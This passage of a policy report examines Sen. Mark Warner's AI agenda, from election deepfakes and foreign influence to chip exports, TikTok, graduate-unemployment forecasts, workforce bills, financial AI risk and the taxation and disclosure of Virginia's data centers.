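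He also published the replies, which may have been the most useful result of the letters. The Brennan Center's *AI Elections Accord Evaluations* (2025), from a policy institute at New York University's law school, grades signatories on each commitment and lists replies to Warner among its sources. The Brennan Center criticized the accord for having no agreed measures of progress and no role for independent auditors, so outsiders often could not judge what a company had done.

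### The September 2024 hearing

On September 18, 2024, 48 days before the presidential election, Warner chaired a hearing with Kent Walker of Alphabet, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. *US Senate Intelligence Committee Hearing on Election Protection* (Hendrix, 2024) noted that Elon Musk's X declined to send anyone. X had answered Warner's letter, but Warner complained that some of the worst activity was taking place on X.

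*Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2025), the Senate Intelligence Committee's official transcript, records that Warner began with slides of Russian web pages that looked exactly like Fox News and the Washington Post, down to the names of real reporters. Sen. Mark Kelly pointed out that only the web address showed they were fake, for instance by ending in ".pm" rather than ".com". Warner conceded that the pages "may not be what we thought of as AI". The Munich accord was also too narrow to cover such pages, because a copied layout with an invented article is neither a fake recording nor a fake image of a candidate.

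Smith described two cases that did involve AI. He said that Microsoft had that morning seen a Russian group post a video altered with AI to make Vice President Kamala Harris appear to say things she had not said. The other case was in Slovakia, where a fake recording appeared two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. In it, a journalist and the leader of a pro-European party seemed to discuss how to buy votes. Smith said a Russian group released it on Telegram through the account of a senior Slovak official's spouse. A senior Russian official accused the United States of the same plot later that day. Besides AI, the operation also relied on timing, a credible source and official amplification.

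Smith thought the 48 hours before the vote would be the most dangerous. Warner agreed but said the 48 hours after the polls closed could be just as bad. Paul also reported this exchange in *US Senate committee questions tech executives about election threats*. After the polls closed, a false story about the count could do a lot of damage in a close race, and voters could no longer respond to it at the polls.

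Warner asked how many Americans had seen the fake pages and how much advertising Russian actors had bought. Walker answered that Google's review of 2016 had found less than $4,000 of such spending. Warner replied that, according to the Treasury Department, Google and Meta had repeatedly let Russian influence actors use their ad tools, as recently as that January. Walker said he was happy to provide the data.

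They agreed most firmly about the fake news pages. Marco Rubio, then the committee's vice chairman, said platforms should take them down, and Smith noted that the pages violated the newspapers' trademarks, so nobody had to decide whether the story was true. Beyond that, the companies "had few answers", according to The Record's *Iran vs. Trump, and Russia vs. Harris* (2024).

Rubio raised a harder case, in which Russian accounts spread the posts of an American who opposes aid to Ukraine. Removing those accounts may make the American look like a Russian asset, even though the opinion is sincere and legal. Rubio recalled that 51 former intelligence officials had wrongly suggested that a story about Hunter Biden's laptop was Russian disinformation, and that platforms had restricted the story. Warner answered that Americans may say what they like, "no matter how crazy", and that he was concerned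 about foreign intelligence services amplifying it.

That distinction works only if a company can tell who is foreign, and Smith said it could do so "not always, but often". Clegg said Meta looks for networks of fake accounts rather than forbidden opinions. This is the best available answer to Rubio because it leaves the American's own post alone, although it can't prevent the stigma Rubio described.

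### What the fakes did, and what the government cut

AI deception affected the 2024 elections less than Warner had feared. Russian actors used manipulated media against a vice-presidential candidate, and an American cloned President Biden's voice for robocalls in New Hampshire, but Warner wrote in a March 2026 letter to technology companies that these efforts "largely failed" to affect the elections in a meaningful way. The Brennan Center also noted that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the result of any major election, though it argued that focusing on what is immediately measurable misses a deeper threat to democracy. That may be true, but it is hard to justify a specific law by pointing to a harm that nobody can measure.

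Warner replies that the tools have improved enormously since then. In the same letter, he asked 17 companies for visible watermarks, fast channels for news organizations to check suspect media, and a public database of fakes that broke the platforms' rules. The National Republican Senatorial Committee had just provided a domestic example by releasing AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate.

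It is too early to judge how much AI deception affected the 2026 midterms. The intelligence agencies took about four months to publish their assessment of the 2020 election, and since then the government has closed or cut several of the offices that would collect evidence for such an assessment.

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She said this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "weaponization". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect election systems, put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, stopped funding a center that shared threat warnings with local election offices. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem argued that CISA had strayed from its mission into policing speech. That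 August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, calling it redundant and saying the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

Warner criticized the cuts. When Gabbard announced hers, he agreed that her office needed reform but said he did not trust her to carry it out, because she had politicized intelligence. By 2026 he was telling the companies that an "abrupt pullback in federal resources" made their own efforts more important.

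The administration's reasons stem from the objection Rubio raised at the hearing. As secretary of state, Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025. The free-speech argument is serious when officials press a platform to remove an American's post, but it is a much weaker reason to stop warning a county clerk about hackers.

### Chips

Warner's largest legislative success against China was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Its core was the subsidies from the CHIPS for America Act, which he and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced in 2020. The 2022 law provides about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to build and modernize chip factories in the United States and about $11 billion for research and development. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing. Companies that take the grants generally cannot expand advanced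 chip production in China for ten years.

The law matters for AI because Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the advanced chips used to train large models. New factories take years to reduce dependence on Taiwan, and they do not directly improve American models.

According to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Asterisk of Optimism* (2026), Warner has said the CHIPS Act passed because its backers presented it as a national security necessity, and he wants to make the same case for education and economic guardrails. The comparison is a bit optimistic, since the CHIPS Act gave companies money and guardrails usually impose costs on them.

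He also wants to keep China from getting the best American chips. In August 2025, he and five other Democratic senators urged Trump to reverse a deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. They objected to trading a national security control for a share of sales. When Trump approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip that December, Warner called the administration's export policy haphazard and transactional.

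Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban sends those customers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Warner takes that competition seriously, and complained in December, in part, that the administration had no coherent strategy for getting the world's developers to build on American chips and software. But every advanced chip sold to China also eases its shortage of computing power now, and limits on sales have support in both parties. New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026) describes senators discussing tighter export rules at a June 2026 hearing.

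### The RESTRICT Act and TikTok

In March 2023 Warner and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the RESTRICT Act to address foreign technology already in use in the United States. It would have let the Commerce Department review communications and information technology from six adversaries (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) and restrict or ban anything that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also have required the department to prioritize certain fields, including AI.

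The bill was partly a response to Trump's failed attempt in 2020 to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He used an emergency powers law, but courts blocked the ban because that law has an exception protecting the exchange of information and creative works. Warner's bill would have created a separate power without that exception.

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, called the bill far too broad. It defined covered transactions loosely, limited court review and shielded much of the process from public records requests. It also set criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison for evading a ban, which critics feared could apply to someone who used a virtual private network to reach a banned app. Warner's office replied that the bill was aimed at companies such as Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok,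 and would not be used against individual users. The sponsors probably meant this, but prosecutors work from the text of a law, so the text should have ruled out such prosecutions.

In an interview with Warner that year, *Sen. Warner on the RESTRICT Act, AI, Bipartisanship on China*, Jordan Schneider described a "sledgehammer versus scalpel" divide in Congress. The RESTRICT Act was a bit of both, because it would have given officials a very broad power to use on one product at a time.

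In April 2024, Congress passed a narrower law, which Warner supported. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The president can apply the law to other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it gives the Commerce Department no general power over foreign technology.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then declined to enforce it and repeatedly extended the deadline. Warner said this flouted the law. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app, with Oracle and two investment firms each holding 15% and ByteDance keeping just under 20%. ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, so the break may not fully address Warner's main fear, that Beijing could influence what Americans see.

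### Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

The strongest political argument against Warner's testing bills is that they would help China. On September 13, 2026, Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he didn't want to give up the American edge. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slowdown across the leading companies, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

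Warner appeared on the same program two days after Trump's remarks. In the interview, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), he argued that the country could do so without losing the race to China. He had made the argument at more length in his July floor speech, published by his office, where he applied his point about rules and trust to American leadership and said the country has to build "the most trusted" models as well as the best ones. Keeping the lead also depends on security, since a rival that steals a model gets the benefit of the work without doing it.

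In February, Warner said that a few guardrails would help the United States compete without turning the public against AI (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). He warned that if the gains from AI aren't widely shared, populists on the left and right will "shut down that innovation".

Warner's opponents can accept that trust and security are valuable, but they deny that the government can require them without slowing American companies enough to matter. They believe that whoever has the most capable model wins the customers and the military advantage, and that any delay imposed only on American companies helps China.

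Warner shares more of this reasoning than his bills suggest. In March 2026, he called a moratorium on new data centers "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). So he agrees that a long enough delay would help China, and the dispute is about how long is too long. A company could use much of the 45 days' notice in his September bill for its own tests and final preparations, so the actual delay might be much shorter. But any delay matters more as Chinese companies get closer, and PBS News Hour's *China's latest AI model threatens U.S. lead in tech race* (2026) describes them narrowing the gap despite having far less computing power.

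Since 2023, China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government before release. Those reviews mostly concern political content, so they are a poor model for American testing, but they make it harder to argue that any review before release would cause the United States to fall behind China.

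## Jobs, financial risk and data centers

Warner's most dramatic forecasts about AI concern jobs. He expects companies to automate entry-level office work in fields such as finance, software and human resources. He thinks AI will create jobs in the long run, but he has asked how anyone will reach the middle of a career if companies eliminate the jobs where people start.

### The forecasts and the numbers

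In November 2025 Warner said unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% in two to three years (Fore, 2025, *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger ‘unprecedented’ social disruption*). Four months later, when the rate was 5.6%, he offered to bet a conference audience that it would go to "30 or 35% within the next two years" (Munis, 2026, *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years*). In July he predicted significant losses in white-collar work over two to five years but gave no figure. For comparison, unemployment in the whole US workforce peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression.

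The rate has fallen slightly so far. The latest estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is 5.2%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). It would have to rise almost sixfold by March 2028 for Warner to win his bet.

Published unemployment rates for recent graduates differ partly because they cover different age groups. The New York Fed counts graduates aged 22 to 27, while HR Dive cites a rate of 9.7% in September 2025 for graduates aged 20 to 24, many of whom had just left college. Comparing that 9.7% with the New York Fed's current 5.2% would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

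AI could also do a lot of damage to careers without pushing unemployment anywhere near 30%, because a graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst and works in a café counts as employed. The New York Fed calls such people underemployed, and they make up 42.5% of recent graduates. The share was the same at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020.

Economists disagree about whether AI has had any of these effects yet. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the evidence on both sides. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers, which does not mean that 16% of them lost their jobs. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that companies adopting AI employed fewer junior staff relative to senior staff, mainly because they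 hired fewer junior staff. But Chandar, using a government household survey, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

There are other explanations for the weak market:

- **Timing.** Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told readers of a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the graduate gap emerged when companies had barely begun to deploy AI. He blamed interest rates, trade uncertainty and slowing immigration, among other things.
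- **Low hiring everywhere.** The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that hiring is weak across industries, including those that employ few young graduates.
- **Remote work.** New York Fed research reported by CBS News attributes most of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test of Warner's forecast so far. It covers June, July and August 2026, because new graduates enter the job market in summer and AI use at work had become widespread. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed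 raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

The evidence therefore gives some support to Warner's claim about who would suffer first, but very little to his numbers. Munis also cited a survey of chief financial officers who expected AI to eliminate only 0.4% of jobs in 2026. Small job losses in summer 2026 don't rule out large ones in 2028, particularly when the technology is improving so quickly. But a forecast of 30% assumes a sudden break from the current data, and the reason Warner gives for expecting one is mostly his conversations with the industry. He said in March that AI executives were deliberately softening their predictions.

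### Measuring the losses

Warner wants to measure the disruption first and then pay for the transition. "Good policy starts with good data," he said in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), published by his office.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Warner wrote with Josh Hawley, would make publicly traded companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter. They would report how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacated positions they decided not to fill. The department would decide which private companies must also report, and would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter.

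A layoff counts if it is "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating the person's work, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims clerks in a quarter when it installs an AI system, loses customers and moves some work abroad. It could defend reporting almost any number from zero to 100. It may also have a motive to report too many or too few, and the bill sets no penalty for a wrong number. OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, while a company worried about public anger could understate AI's role.

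The bill also doesn't count some of the jobs that worry Warner most. He told Virginia reporters in July that the government should count positions that companies never offer because of automation, since "that's where I think a lot of the transition will come" (Belmore (2026), in *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*). Under the Hawley bill, an unfilled position counts only if somebody held it during the previous quarter, as when a clerk quits and isn't replaced. The count would therefore leave out new clerk positions that a growing company would once have added.

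Warner later introduced the Workforce Transparency Act with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. Under the bill, companies could choose to give the Labor Department anonymous data on which tasks people use AI for, and where. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office. AI developers can see patterns of use that an employer survey would miss. But they can't tell from accountants' use of a chatbot whether a firm then hired fewer accountants, so this data would be most useful alongside the Hawley bill's job counts.

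In March 2026, Warner asked the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on AI's effect on workers. In separate letters to 23 agency heads, he asked about the government's own use of AI. Barnabi reports in *Sen. Mark Warner warns federal leaders to collect data on AI use* that agencies had listed nearly 1,200 current and planned uses in fiscal year 2022, such as speeding up disability decisions, but had published little about the results. Warner wanted measurable evidence that each use helped the agency do its job, and asked how agencies considered feedback from their employees and contractors.

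The Economy of the Future Commission would turn such evidence into proposals. Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill to create it in March 2026. Members of Congress and outside experts would publish expected changes in employment within seven months, and recommendations on training, unemployment insurance and taxes within 13. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from Warner's office, lists backers including Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have little to lose by supporting a study. The timetable also fits badly with Warner's forecast. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day he introduced it, the final report would have arrived in April 2027, less than a year before the deadline for his bet.

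### Paying for the transition

Warner introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) on July 21, 2026, as part of the package he presented on the Senate floor. For five years, the fund would pay for training accounts, tuition, grants to employers who retain or redeploy staff, and better labor statistics. The money would come from withdrawing a tax break on AI data center equipment.

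The Labor Department would identify groups in trouble from indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records and entry-level hiring, and recent graduates would be among those with priority. Workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, which avoids the attribution problem that weakens the Hawley bill. Some of the money would go to people who lost work for other reasons, but they need much the same help.

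Under the tuition grants, a student would pay a third of the course's cost on enrolling and another third after dropping out. On a $9,000 course, someone who doesn't finish would pay $3,000 up front and $6,000 in all. The rule discourages people from signing up carelessly, but it could also put off the people the grants are for, since somebody who has just lost a salary may not want to risk the money.

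Warner himself has made the best case against the fund. In March he said that government retraining programs "have mostly been bullshit", and joked that the old advice to teach everyone to code was completely wrong. *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI* (Egitto, 2026) reported that he has also complained that AI executives can't say what people should train for. The bill tries to do better by requiring training providers to report their students' later employment and earnings, and by favoring programs whose employers promise to interview or hire graduates. It would also test alternatives such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a lower-paid job. Wage insurance may be more useful than training if nobody can predict which skills will last.

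### Financial risk

Warner and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act in December 2023. It deals with two dangers.

One financial risk is that many firms will rely on the same few models. If hundreds of funds use one model and it recommends selling after a piece of news, they may all sell at once. The falling price can then lead the model to recommend more selling. Each fund may have behaved sensibly on its own, so a regulator who examines them one at a time could miss the problem.

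Another financial risk is market manipulation with synthetic content. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and US stocks briefly dipped. Someone who bet on a fall before posting such an image could make money in minutes, even if officials debunked it quickly.

The 2023 bill would have required the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators, to coordinate a response to both dangers, find gaps in existing rules and examination standards, and recommend how to fill them. It would also have tripled penalties for securities violations committed with AI and made anyone who used a model responsible for its compliance with securities law. The council's review matters more for the danger of funds selling together, which the penalties would do little to prevent because following the same advice is not a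 crime.

On July 23, 2026, PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026) reported that Warner planned to reintroduce the bill in the coming weeks. Whether he has since done so is unconfirmed.

Warner's other financial proposal, from later in 2026, concerns how companies pay for AI rather than how financial firms use it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a news page from his office, describes under the headline "Systemic risk" a bipartisan bill to gather more information on the interconnected funding behind AI. Builders of data centers borrow heavily, so if AI earns less than they expect, their lenders could lose money too, whether or not those lenders use AI themselves.

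### Northern Virginia's data centers

Much of that construction is in Warner's home state. Northern Virginia, particularly Loudoun County, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in December 2024 that the region had about 13% of the world's data center capacity, and that unconstrained growth would double the state's electricity demand within ten years. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centers already used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

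Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would require data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more to report their monthly water and electricity use, peak demand, emissions and how often they ran their backup generators. Centers used exclusively by the federal government would be exempt, and those it shares would have special disclosure standards. A company that knowingly failed to report, or reported falsely, could pay up to $100,000 a day in penalties. Nondisclosure agreements could not block the required reports.

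In July Warner said that not knowing what their local government has given away drives people "the craziest", and that communities should see these secrecy agreements before officials offer any benefits. But under his bill, the operator of a new data center would file its first estimates 180 days before opening, when the county has already approved the project and construction is well advanced. The bill also doesn't require anyone to disclose local tax breaks. It contains no rules to stop data centers from raising household electric bills or to keep them away from homes, although Belmore reported that it would do both. On distance from homes, it only requires operators to report the setback requirements that already apply to them.

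### What the tax break is worth

The bill's other half concerns bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct much or all of the cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year, instead of over several years as usual. The 2025 tax law restored the 100% deduction for property placed in service after January 19, 2025, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

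Suppose a profitable company that pays the 21% corporate tax rate buys $1 billion of servers. Deducting their cost will save it $210 million in tax with or without bonus depreciation. Without the bonus, the company would spread the deductions over six tax years, the usual schedule for computers.

| Year | Tax saved with the bonus | Tax saved without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210.0 million | $42.0 million |
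| 2 | 0 | $67.2 million |
| 3 | 0 | $40.3 million |
| 4 | 0 | $24.2 million |
| 5 | 0 | $24.2 million |
| 6 | 0 | $12.1 million |
| Total | $210.0 million | $210.0 million |

The company gains by getting the money sooner. If it could earn 7% a year on that money, the slower deductions would be worth about $187 million at the start, so the bonus is worth roughly $23 million, or 2.3% of the servers' price.

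In the first year without the bonus, the Treasury would collect an extra $168 million from this company, but it would give it all back through larger deductions in years two to six. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that the disclosure bill's tax change would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it in the first five, and would be losing money by 2034. The workforce fund would receive the early revenue and close before the losses began, so later budgets would pay for much of the training.

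### Two bills that don't fit together

Warner introduced both bills on the same day. They would change the same paragraphs of the tax code in different ways, and neither refers to the other. The disclosure bill would permanently deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers unless they earned a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a green building rating system, or met an equivalent standard. The workforce bill would deny it to all AI data centers for five years, whether or not they were certified.

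If Congress passed both bills as written, a company that paid for a greener building could still lose the tax break, so the incentive to build one would disappear for five years. Congress could fix this by putting the green exemption in both bills, but then every certified data center would reduce the fund for workers. It could also withdraw the tax break from everyone for five years and start the green exemption afterwards. That would protect the fund, but companies would build many of the data centers now planned with no incentive to make them efficient.

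### Objections from both sides

Lautz and his colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes special taxes on particular industries, argue that the change would complicate the tax code and could push AI investment overseas. They also point out that the bill counts a data center as an AI data center if at least 20% of it is for AI, but doesn't explain how to measure that share. Floor space, electricity and computing time could each give a different answer. This is a good objection, and Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence that specifies which measure to use.

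The warning about investment is weaker. The Tax Foundation's own model estimates the long-run cost to the economy at less than 0.05%, and a cost of 2.3% of the price of equipment is unlikely to decide where most companies build when electricity is so scarce. In the framework his office published, Warner says the workforce fund is not meant to slow innovation. He argues that if federal tax policy helps pay for the machines, it should also help the workers they displace.

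Many residents and environmental groups want more than disclosure. The Sierra Club's Virginia chapter called the disclosure bill "a critical first step" in a statement released by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) and asked for further reforms at every level of government. In a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed ending bonus depreciation for new data centers because demand is so strong that companies will build them anyway. He would also tax data center operators' revenue. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop new construction.

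Warner rejects a moratorium because he thinks it would help China. But he takes the anger behind it seriously, and in September he linked Virginia residents' opposition to data centers in their neighborhoods to wider unease about AI. Disclosure would give those residents better evidence in disputes with the county or the power company. It would not lower their electric bills, and people who already live beside a data center may not need more information about it.
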